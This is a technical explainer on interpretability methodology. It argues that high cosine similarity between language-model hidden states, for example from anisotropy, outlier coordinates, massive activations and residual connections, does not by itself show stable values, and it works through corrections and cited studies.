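# Pitfalls of using hidden-state similarity as evidence of stable values in language models

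## What is claimed when similar hidden states are read as stable values?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that it uses to predict the next token. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record these states and calculate how similar they are between two prompts, two layers or two moments in a conversation. The scores are often very high. Stable values are priorities, such as honesty or security, that keep guiding a model's choices as the situation changes. Some researchers conclude from high similarity scores that a model has such values, or a stable identity, but this conclusion requires much more evidence.

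### Hidden states and cosine similarity

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each token enters the stack as a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector twice. Attention heads add information from the tokens up to that point. A feed-forward block then adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector. For one token at layer l:

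x(l) = x(l − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum is called the residual stream, and a hidden state is its value for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears throughout this literature, has 32 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 32,000 hidden states, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. Before comparing two texts, a researcher has to pick a layer and a pooling rule, which turns many token vectors into one. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) averages over all the tokens of a document. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations turn by turn, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply, and takes the state at the first token of each answer. These choices matter because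 an average over a document mostly reflects its topic, while a state at a single token may have more to do with what comes next.

The usual score is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Some papers instead report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, or 0.04 here. Doubling every entry of a would change neither number, because both depend only on direction. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and two random vectors with thousands of entries will almost always score near 0. Compared with that baseline, 0.96 is very high, but hidden states from even unrelated texts can score well above zero, a tendency called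 anisotropy.

### Values, value estimates and value vectors

The word "value" has at least three meanings in papers on language models, and only one of them is at issue here.

Papers that use "value" to mean a guiding priority mostly borrow their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide people's lives, and names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement are compatible and opposites such as stimulation and tradition tend to conflict. Almost any action serves some values at the expense of others, and Schwartz (2022) holds that the trade-off among the relevant values guides what people do. We therefore learn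 little from a person's endorsement of both security and self-direction until we see which they put first when the two conflict.

In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, "value" has an older technical meaning, the reward a system can expect from a given situation onward. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something like this in the open model Qwen3-8B and found a direction in its hidden states that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Pushing the hidden states up along this direction made the model less likely to stop and correct itself on mathematics problems. The direction estimates progress, so a model could score high on it whatever priorities it was pursuing.

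The word "value" also has two technical meanings unrelated to priorities. Attention heads multiply each token's state by a weight matrix to get a value vector, which is the content that the head passes along. Ferrando and colleagues also describe a reading of the feed-forward block as a memory of "keys" and "values". A finding that value vectors are stable may therefore not concern a model's priorities at all.

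### Three measurements that share a formula

Looking for a guiding priority in a hidden state requires some idea of how it would be stored there. A common view is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple version in which the hidden state is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ is the model's vector for concept i. For example, a state might combine vectors for French, cooking, a polite register and a priority such as caution.

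How far this holds has to be tested case by case. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some transformers, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some linear function of the hidden state predicts it with an average error below a fixed tolerance.

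It matters that a feature is named exactly. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black stones from white ones. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent. Since labelling made this much difference for a game piece, it is reasonable to be somewhat suspicious about what a direction labelled "honesty" represents.

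With directions available, there are three quantities that a paper might report as a cosine.

Raw similarity is cos(h₁, h₂), the cosine similarity of two unprocessed hidden states. It depends on everything the states encode, including topic, language, layout and tone. The model's supposed value, if the states encode it at all, is only one of many contributors.

Direction similarity compares two directions that researchers have fitted to many examples. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, fit one for each of Schwartz's ten values. They collect a model's replies to real user queries, have another model sort the replies by whether they express the value, average the hidden states over the tokens of each reply, and subtract:

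v = (mean state of replies that express the value) − (mean state of replies that do not)

Subtracting one group's hidden states from the other's cancels out whatever the groups have in common. The cosine between two directions found this way shows how separately a model encodes two values, or whether two ways of fitting the same value produce similar directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) makes this comparison for six moral foundations, such as care and fairness, in the small model OLMo-2 1B. At layer 0, the average similarity between different foundations is 0.216, and the closest pair is liberty and authority, at 0.333. These similarities describe how the model represents the foundations, but they don't show whether it favours liberty in any given reply.

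Projection measures how far a hidden state h extends along a direction v, computed as h · v with v scaled to length 1. Jiang and colleagues use a variant, the cosine between each token's state and the fitted axis, averaged over a text. Of the three measures, projection comes closest to measuring how strongly a value is present in a particular state, provided that the direction represents that value.

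Two hidden states can be very similar and still have projections of opposite sign onto a value direction. In the earlier example, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a raw similarity of 0.96. If the value direction is (1, −1)/√2, the projection of a is −0.71 and that of b is +0.71.

Real models also show such gaps. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares averaged hidden states with fitted persona directions, layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averaged states do not change markedly at the layers where the persona directions change most. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can recover persona information in dialogue that raw cosine similarity misses.

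### What a stable value would require

Schwartz's definition was written for people, but it translates into fairly definite demands on a model.

The content that the hidden states share has to be specific to the value, which is hard to ensure. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write texts for and against "security". Only three of the 25 most frequent words on each side were common to both. The texts in favour often used words like "digital" and "financial", so a classifier could have separated the two sets by recognising talk of online banking. When the researchers matched each text with an opposite that kept the same scene and sentence structure, 17 of the 25 words were common to both sides.

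The value also has to persist when wording, topic and role change. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a model's values as the latent and stable preference structure behind its judgments across diverse contexts. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 survey queries to each of 106 models and conclude that such a structure exists. Single answers were much less stable. On an emoji prediction task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half the queries over five runs, at a setting meant to keep randomness low. Predicting emojis is a poor test of how a model weighs security against freedom, but Zhang and colleagues' remedy of treating a value as a distribution of answers seems right. The value is then stable if the centre of the distribution stays the same, even if individual answers vary.

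The value also has to influence choices. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets a similar standard for beliefs, with four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart for values, which are not true or false, but the use condition applies to them directly. A model may encode that a text is about honesty, as it must to summarise the text, without giving honesty any weight in what it does.

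Lee and colleagues draw the same line between the formation of a representation and its use, and researchers have different tools for the two. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property from hidden states, which speaks to formation. The other tools intervene while the model runs:

- Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states, to see how the output changes.
- Ablation removes a direction or component, to see what the model loses.
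- Activation patching replaces a hidden state, or part of one, with that from another input, to see which outputs follow it.

The closest thing to a worked example concerns goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) ask whether a coding model represents its next sub-task, such as checking a list for palindromes, before it starts writing. They require the representation to precede the action, work in different settings, and last until the job is done. They use cosine similarity to test whether it lasts, but with comparison cases. The encoding at the start of a sub-task stayed closer to later encodings of the same sub-task in another programming language than to those of a different sub-task in the same language. They also patched the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, where it triggered the same operation in different code.

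A transformer has too few layers to pass a state forward from token to token for long. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose and test the account that the model instead repeatedly works out its goal from the instructions in its prompt. If so, similar hidden states at two moments may reflect only that the same instructions were in the prompt both times, rather than a stable value.

### Why the inference is tempting

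The inference still has some basis, because texts that mean the same thing tend to get similar hidden states. Vasilenko relies on this regularity in treating an agent's identity document as an anchor for its states. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists truthfulness, political perspective, sycophancy and refusal among the features researchers have found as directions in some models. If a model can encode political leaning as a direction, it could plausibly encode benevolence the same way.

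Some evidence links the geometry of hidden states to lasting behaviour. Simhi and colleagues measured how strongly refusal, sycophancy and hallucination carry over from one turn to the next, and the angle between a model's average hidden states with and without the behaviour. Across three open models and six datasets, the two measures correlated at 0.78. The correlation weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, though a stable value should persist across such changes. The angle also depends on labelled behaviour, so it is a richer measurement than raw similarity.

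A number computed from a model's internals also looks more objective than the model's own account of itself, which can be inconsistent. *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* put 21 introspective prompts to five open models, ten times each, for a total of 1,050 answers. Some models kept to recognisable themes, but none gave a consistent account of itself.

### From "similar" to "stable value", step by step

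The full argument has five steps, each with an assumption that the similarity score cannot supply.

1. The score is high, so the two states are alike in the respect that matters. This assumes that the chosen layer and pooling rule preserved the relevant information.
2. The states are alike, so they have something distinctive in common. This assumes that states with no such connection would have scored clearly lower, which calls for a baseline: comparison pairs that show what to expect if the claim were false.
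3. What they have in common is the value. This assumes that shared topic, wording, language or format does not explain the score, and that the value makes up enough of the state to affect it.
4. The value is stable. This assumes that the inputs differed in ways that could have dislodged it, and that the model was not merely reading the same instructions again. A value that a system prompt supplies may not work like one acquired in training.
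5. The value guides what the model does. This assumes that later computation uses what the states encode, which only an intervention or a well-designed choice can show.

The later steps turn a claim about vectors into a claim about values, and they are also the steps that a paper can most easily imply in its title without arguing for them in the text. Vasilenko's subtitle presents the work as evidence for "persistent agent architecture", but in the text he is careful to claim only that documents with the same meaning occupy a tighter region of the space. The main experiment passed each document through the model once and recorded the hidden states, so the model never had a choice to make.

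## Why are hidden states from unrelated texts already similar?

In many models, hidden states from unrelated texts are already similar because of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's states to point in a common direction. The hidden states of a recipe and a court ruling may have a similarity of 0.6 or even 0.9, and a single coordinate out of thousands can produce most of this effect. High similarity is therefore not evidence of a stable value unless states from unrelated texts score clearly lower.

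### A shared mean raises every score

Suppose a researcher runs many unrelated texts through a model, records one state per text at the same layer, and averages the states to get a vector m. Each state is then the mean plus an individual part d:

h = m + d

By construction, the individual parts average to zero. For two unrelated texts the dot product is

h₁ · h₂ = ‖m‖² + m · d₁ + m · d₂ + d₁ · d₂

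Over many pairs the last three terms average out to about zero, which leaves ‖m‖². The average squared length of a state is ‖m‖² + s², where s² is the individual variance, meaning the average squared length of d. As long as the states have similar lengths, dividing the first quantity by the second gives

expected cosine of unrelated states ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²)

If the mean is as long as a typical individual part, unrelated texts score 0.5. If it is three times as long, they score 0.9.

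The same reasoning covers texts that do have something in common. Let b be the score that unrelated texts get and r the cosine between the two individual parts. Then, approximately,

cosine = b + (1 − b) × r

With b = 0.9, two texts whose individual parts are unrelated (r = 0) score 0.90, and two whose individual parts are fairly similar (r = 0.5) score 0.95. Even texts that depart from the average in roughly opposite ways (r = −0.5) score 0.85. Differences between texts therefore change the score only within a narrow band near the top of the scale.

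### One coordinate among thousands

The mean can spread over many coordinates or sit in a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tell these cases apart by writing cosine similarity as a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging a coordinate's term in the cosine similarity over many random pairs gives that coordinate's contribution to anisotropy. If the contributions are about equal, the anisotropy is spread across the whole space. If one contribution is far larger than the rest, it comes from an outlier dimension, a coordinate whose magnitude is much larger than the others.

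Take two hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 3.1 8B. One coordinate equals 200 in both. Each of the other 4,095 is +1 or −1, independently and at random, so the two states have nothing else in common. The large coordinate adds 200 × 200 = 40,000 to the dot product and the small ones roughly cancel. Each vector has a squared length of 40,000 + 4,095 = 44,095, so

cos ≈ 40,000 / 44,095 ≈ 0.91

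Setting the large coordinate to zero in both vectors lowers the cosine to about 0, give or take 0.02. If the large coordinate is kept and the second state is the exact opposite of the first on all 4,095 small coordinates, the cosine is still (40,000 − 4,095) / 44,095, or about 0.81.

### The measurements of 2019 and 2021

These numbers are realistic. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the hidden states of words sampled at random from different sentences in three language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The hidden states all pointed in similar directions, within a narrow cone.

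Ethayarajh also explained that a similarity score has to be compared with the average for random words. Suppose that one word's states in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If random words average 0, the model hardly distinguishes between the word's uses. But if random words average 0.99, then 0.95 is a low score, because the word's uses are less alike than words picked at random. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from every similarity in that layer. After that adjustment, two words from the same sentence were no more alike in GPT-2 than two random words.

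Timkey and van Schijndel then looked for the coordinates responsible, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and four transformers whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97 percent of it. In the second-to-last layer of another model, XLNet, the average was 0.981, and one coordinate accounted for more than 99 percent. In XLNet's last layer, the leading coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77, which is close to the example above. When the researchers removed the five largest contributors, the average cosine did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of the four models.

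A few axes therefore account for most of the cone, at least in these models. Removing five coordinates also overturned one of the 2019 conclusions. In the full space, GPT-2's states for the same word in two sentences had seemed no more alike than those for two random words, but without those coordinates they were clearly more alike.

An outlier dimension distorts similarity scores more when it varies a lot from token to token, because it then determines which pairs look similar. One that hardly varies raises all the scores by a similar amount and leaves their order unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel correlated the cosines of the same pairs before and after removing coordinates. In BERT's layer 11, the scores computed without one coordinate explained under 5 percent of the variance in the original scores. The largest coordinates responded especially to full stops and to the first position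 in the input, so a ranking of texts by raw similarity could partly reflect punctuation.

### Do transformers have to be like this?

According to an older explanation, rare words cause anisotropy. Training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens in one direction, and the whole space drifts. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubted that this was a complete explanation and tested models where it should not apply. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes, and so have no long tail of rare words, were if anything more anisotropic. In every speech transformer they tested, the average cosine similarity between hidden states was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the convolutional image networks, which have no self-attention, were nearly isotropic, meaning their states had no preferred direction.

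Godey and colleagues also fed random inputs to an untrained transformer block, and its outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were. Adding the same vector to all the inputs made attention sharper, so that each token attended strongly to a few others. They suggest that training favours sharp attention, and that shifting all the hidden states in a common direction is a convenient way to produce it. They found that checkpoints from the training of a BERT model fit this account, but they could not run the same check for speech or images.

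In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large models in the Pythia family are isotropic. They trace this to the final layer normalisation, a rescaling step just before the model predicts the next token. Godey and colleagues also found that one of their image transformers was isotropic and another nearly so. Godey and colleagues make a good case that self-attention encourages anisotropy, but these exceptions mean that "inherent" is too strong a word.

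Despite the Pythia result, states from the middle of the network can be very similar across unrelated texts. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, took the last token's state for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and averaged the cosine similarity between different prompts. The average was around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B and around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with little change from layer to layer. They left out the last layer because its normalisation alters the states drastically. A model's states can apparently be isotropic at the last layer and strongly anisotropic in all the layers before it. A raw score of 0.85 would therefore be remarkable in Llama but ordinary in Pythia.

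Newer work tends to treat anisotropy as a by-product of learning rather than simply a defect. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent words skew the geometry of language that a model is exposed to, so training strengthens a few dominant directions. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to a fixed point during training than those of rare tokens (a correlation of about −0.5), but this pattern was weak or absent in the multilingual EuroBERT models. They also found that a small set of directions fitted to the models' activations captured an unusually large share of the training signal.

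Rudman, Gillman and colleagues argue in *IsoScore* that the average cosine between random pairs is not a proper measure of isotropy, because such a measure should reflect how evenly a model uses its dimensions. This dispute matters less here, since anyone who reports a cosine needs to know the typical cosine between unrelated texts, whether or not it measures isotropy.

### Massive activations

In current models, the most extreme hidden-state values often occur at a few particular tokens, usually including the first. These values, called massive activations, hardly vary with the input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes the usual definition, which requires an entry to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

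*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces these entries to a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's state is about as long as other tokens' states until layer 7, where a normalisation step and the feed-forward block together make it hundreds of times longer. The residual stream then carries the result through the later layers almost unchanged. The paper reports such a layer in models of several sizes and families. From that layer on, the first token's state also points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Qwen3-4B does not add a special start token, so the first token comes from the input itself, and its state points in nearly the same direction even when texts begin with different words.

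In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token's hidden state depends only on that token, not on the rest of the prompt. The cosine similarity between two first-token states therefore provides almost no evidence about values.

Averaging over all the tokens does not necessarily remove the similarity. Suppose two texts of 200 tokens have the same first-token state, which is 500 times as long as each of the other states. The other 199 states all point in one direction in text A and in another in text B, and these directions are perpendicular to each other and to the first token's state. The first token contributes 500² = 250,000 to the dot product of the two sums, each of which has a squared length of 250,000 + 199² = 289,601. The averages therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.86, although the texts have nothing in common after the first token. Leaving that token out reduces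 the similarity to 0.

The size of the problem varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, the extreme values coincide with a collapse in the middle of the network, where a few directions account for over 90 percent of the variance.

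Chance appears to determine which coordinates carry the massive activations. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no coordinate appeared in the top three of more than one version. Within a version, the top three settled early in training, and in the versions checked with ten unrelated passages, they stayed the same across all ten. The size of the activations depended on weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks a model's weights. Peak magnitude fell roughly with the square root of that setting. Two models with the same values could therefore differ in how similar their hidden states look because their developers chose different training settings.

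### Does the model need them?

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations do anything useful, and *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) summarizes both positions. Some regard them as an artifact, because changes to the attention mechanism can shrink them with little or no loss in performance. Others regard them as functional, citing an earlier experiment in which zeroing only the largest few made a model collapse. They explain the function by noting that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first token serves as a sink.

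Vemula tested the artifact view, that massive activations exist only because a single residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and output channel. The test split the stream into a scratchpad that layers could overwrite and a protected channel from which the model read its answer. If the artifact view were correct, the protected channel should have had no massive activations. In models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, they still appeared there, smaller than in a standard model but more concentrated on the first token. Penalising frequent writes to the channel increased this concentration.

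Vemula takes this as evidence that the effect has a function, but one comparison model weakens the case. A standard transformer with normalised queries and keys reduced the outlier by about as much, and at the larger scale it also removed the concentration on the first token. It predicted text about as well as the other models, so a small model can evidently perform comparably without most of the effect.

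In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9 percent by masking a tenth of the first token's coordinates, selected by the model's normalisation weights. But masking all the coordinates in a model that had not been trained that way cut accuracy to 37.9 percent. McClendon and colleagues suggest that a large state at the first token may also play a role during training by damping the learning signals that accumulate there.

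Even if the model needs the coordinates that make its hidden states similar, that doesn't strengthen the inference from similarity to values. A coordinate can be necessary and still be constant across texts, in which case it raises the similarity between any two texts, including texts that express opposite values.

### Outliers can also distort fitted directions

Comparing fitted directions does not always avoid these problems, even though subtracting one group of states from another should cancel what they share. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) show this in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They fitted a direction for negation in each of four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese), using 150 pairs of negative and positive sentences per language. They then measured how similar the four directions were before and after setting the largest coordinate to zero.

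| Model | Share of squared length in the largest coordinate | Mean cosine before | Mean cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Before the correction, the two larger Gemma models seem to represent negation almost identically in all four languages, far more so than Qwen or Llama. After the correction, all six models score between 0.64 and 0.68.

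The formula from the start of this section accounts for the jump. In Gemma-3-4B, the outlier holds about 89 percent of each direction's squared length, and the remaining coordinates have a cosine of 0.643. The formula therefore predicts a similarity of 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.643 = 0.96, which matches the uncorrected figure. Subtraction cancels a coordinate only if its average is the same in both groups, and when a coordinate is this large, even a slight difference in its average outweighs the differences in all the other coordinates. In Gemma-3-1B, the outlier was large in some languages and negligible in others, so it lowered the similarity instead.

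Nguyen and colleagues also found that the coordinate that supplied most of the similarity had almost nothing to do with negation. They removed it from the directions, rescaled the directions to their original length, and used them to steer the models. This changed the rate at which steering added or removed a "not" by less than one percentage point on average, and by four points at most.

### What the corrections remove

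Researchers have several ways of correcting for anisotropy, and each discards something different.

Centring subtracts the mean state of a reference set of texts from every state. This removes the shared component m, so unrelated texts score about 0 and the cosine becomes r, the similarity of the individual parts. Subtracting the random-pair average b from the score, as Ethayarajh did, does not recover r. When b is 0.9 and r is 0.5, it leaves 0.05, which looks negligible.

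Centring does not remove the effect of an outlier coordinate whose value varies between texts. Suppose that the large coordinate in the earlier example is 100 in half of all texts and 300 in the other half. After centring it is −100 or +100, and every pair of unrelated texts scores about +0.71 if the two texts have the same value and about −0.71 if they don't. Timkey and van Schijndel found this problem in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where centring helped little.

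The similarity score also cannot isolate a value that is always present to the same degree, with or without centring. If a model gave honesty the same weight in every text, whatever marked this in its hidden states would be part of the mean, and centring would remove it. Without centring, it would be mixed with everything else that never changes, such as the massive activations.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that the coordinate at 100 or 300 becomes −1 or +1 and counts no more than any other. Timkey and van Schijndel tried several corrections and checked how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardising did best, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. However, it gives coordinates that carry mostly noise the same weight as the rest. Human ratings of word similarity are also a weak guide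 to which correction best preserves information about values.

Removing top components means centring the states and then deleting the directions along which they vary most. A common rule is to delete one direction for every hundred coordinates, which would be about 41 in Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike the other corrections, this removes dominant directions that do not align with a single coordinate. But the result depends on how many directions one deletes, and no number gave a significant improvement in GPT-2's last layer. The deleted directions may also reflect real differences between the texts, possibly including the value being studied.

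Zeroing outliers is the most targeted correction because it removes only one or a few named coordinates, which makes it easy to report and check. These coordinates differ between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so researchers have to find them each time. Zeroing also doesn't correct for a mean that is spread over many coordinates.

Rank-based measures replace each entry with its rank within its own vector and then correlate the ranks. They require no reference texts. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the entry of 200 becomes the highest rank and adds about 0.001 to the score instead of 0.91. However, the outlier still ranks highest in every text, and if the mean vector is spread over many coordinates, it would still make the rankings of unrelated texts agree. Rank correlation improved the match with human ratings in all the models Timkey and van Schijndel tested,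 but often by less than standardising did.

Researchers can overcorrect for this similarity. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that full isotropy is incompatible with clusters and makes linear classification harder. If texts that express a value form a cluster, forcing the states to spread evenly could destroy the pattern a researcher is looking for. A corrected score may also fail to recover what the raw score missed, as the study of persona in dialogue models found.

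An outlier coordinate may also carry information that the model uses. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the dominant coordinates in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet with hardly any effect on the predicted words. The gap between these coordinates' effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, and across the models they often mattered more than ordinary coordinates. Researchers therefore have to test whether an outlier is safe to ignore for each model and each property, by removing it while the model runs and checking whether the relevant behaviour changes. Nguyen and colleagues ran this test for negation, then zeroed the coordinate only when computing similarities and left it in place for their main steering experiments.

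## Does similarity across layers show that a value persists through the network?

High similarity between layers is weak evidence of a value, because a transformer's design makes nearby layers similar whatever the text is about. Low similarity between directions fitted at different layers is also hard to interpret, since a model can encode the same information differently at different layers. Information that survives from the first layer to the last has persisted only while the model processed one input, whereas a value in Schwartz's sense has to persist across situations.

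### Residual connections make nearby layers similar

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the existing state in place. Suppose that every layer adds an update one fifth as long as the current state and perpendicular to everything already there. If the state starts with length 1, its length after one layer is √(1 + 0.2²) = √1.04 ≈ 1.02. The dot product of the old and new states is still 1, so their cosine similarity is 1/1.02 ≈ 0.98. Every further layer multiplies the length by the same factor. For two layers k apart, this gives

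cos(h(l), h(l + k)) = 1.04^(−k/2)

The calculation uses no information about the text, yet it gives a similarity of 0.82 after ten layers and 0.54 after 31, the distance from the first layer to the last in Llama 3.1 8B.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found very high similarities between neighbouring layers in Llama and Qwen models, often close to 1. They attribute this to anisotropy, but the residual connection would produce high scores even without it. According to *OrthoRank* (2025), a token's similarity to its earlier state in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B falls as the gap between layers widens, and is low by the final layer. The first token is an exception because its massive activation keeps its state almost unchanged.

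A single outlier can inflate the measured similarity between layers. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the early layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, are almost identical over spans of more than 15 layers. Much of that similarity disappeared when the researchers removed the largest outlier from the calculation. Doing the same for Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its similarity scores.

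Neighbouring layers can have a high similarity score even when the later layer adds something new. In the calculation above, everything that each layer adds is new, and neighbours still score 0.98. The score would be the same whether the update concerned the model's priorities or punctuation. Some researchers nevertheless treat a high score between neighbours as a sign that the later layer does little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies layers with similarities above 0.95 as idle.

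### The same information can change direction

Suppose the hidden state at one layer is (20, 1, 0) for texts that express a value and (20, −1, 0) for texts that don't. The next layer adds (0, 0, √3) to the first group and (0, 0, −√3) to the second. A value direction fitted at the first layer is (0, 1, 0), and one fitted at the second is (0, 1, √3)/2. These directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, although each text's states at the two layers have a cosine similarity of 0.996.

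The direction can turn by 60 degrees with little effect on the similarity between the full hidden states, because it makes up such a small part of them. The old direction still separates the two groups at the second layer exactly as well as it did at the first. A low cosine between the two directions therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information, or even that the old direction no longer separates the groups.

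Jiang and colleagues found a sharp turn of this kind in Qwen3-8B's value axis, which reflects whether the model is on the right track, not its priorities. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies with +1 or −1. In the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule, they averaged the hidden states of the tokens before the text satisfies the rule, and separately those of the tokens after. The value axis at each layer is the difference between the two averages.

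The axes before and after layer 13 are nearly orthogonal, while those in the middle-to-late layers resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the representation emerges in the middle of the network. The change in direction alone can't establish this, because the model might already have tracked its progress along a different direction. Testing a layer's axis on rules not used to fit it is more direct. At layers 21 and 22, the axis passed this test on 25 new rules with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen token from after the point scores higher than one from before it, so chance is 0.5.

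The direction that represents a concept often changes considerably across the layers where the concept forms. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the directions at the start and end of those layers for 493 combinations of concept and model. The average cosine similarity was 0.285, and 91.5 percent of the combinations scored below 0.5.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied risk-taking, which is closer to a priority. They used nine methods to fit directions for it in four open models. The absolute cosine similarity between a direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers it was close to chance. The exception was a method that built directions from the model's own replies in a risk-seeking persona. Those directions kept a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 even at 14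 to 16 layers apart. How stable a direction looks across layers therefore depends partly on how researchers fit it.

Comparisons within a layer were steadier. The directions that changed what the models reported about themselves were nearly orthogonal to those that changed their choices in gambling tasks, at every depth where the researchers applied them. To summarise such relations across the network, they computed the cosine within each layer and then averaged the cosines. Averaging each direction over the layers first would have combined vectors that are nearly orthogonal to one another, and the two methods gave results that differed by a factor of about eight.

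### Distance, angle and control over the next token

Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two states, depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos(a, b)

Two hidden states of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 10 apart. If a later layer makes both four times as long without changing the angle between them, they are 40 apart.

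*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (2026) found that distances between prompts generally grew with depth, whether the prompts were meaningful, unrelated to each other or strings of random tokens. This was mainly because the hidden-state vectors grew longer. Differences in topic became visible only when the researchers centred the states and compared them by cosine. A growing distance between two prompts across layers may therefore reflect only an increase in vector length.

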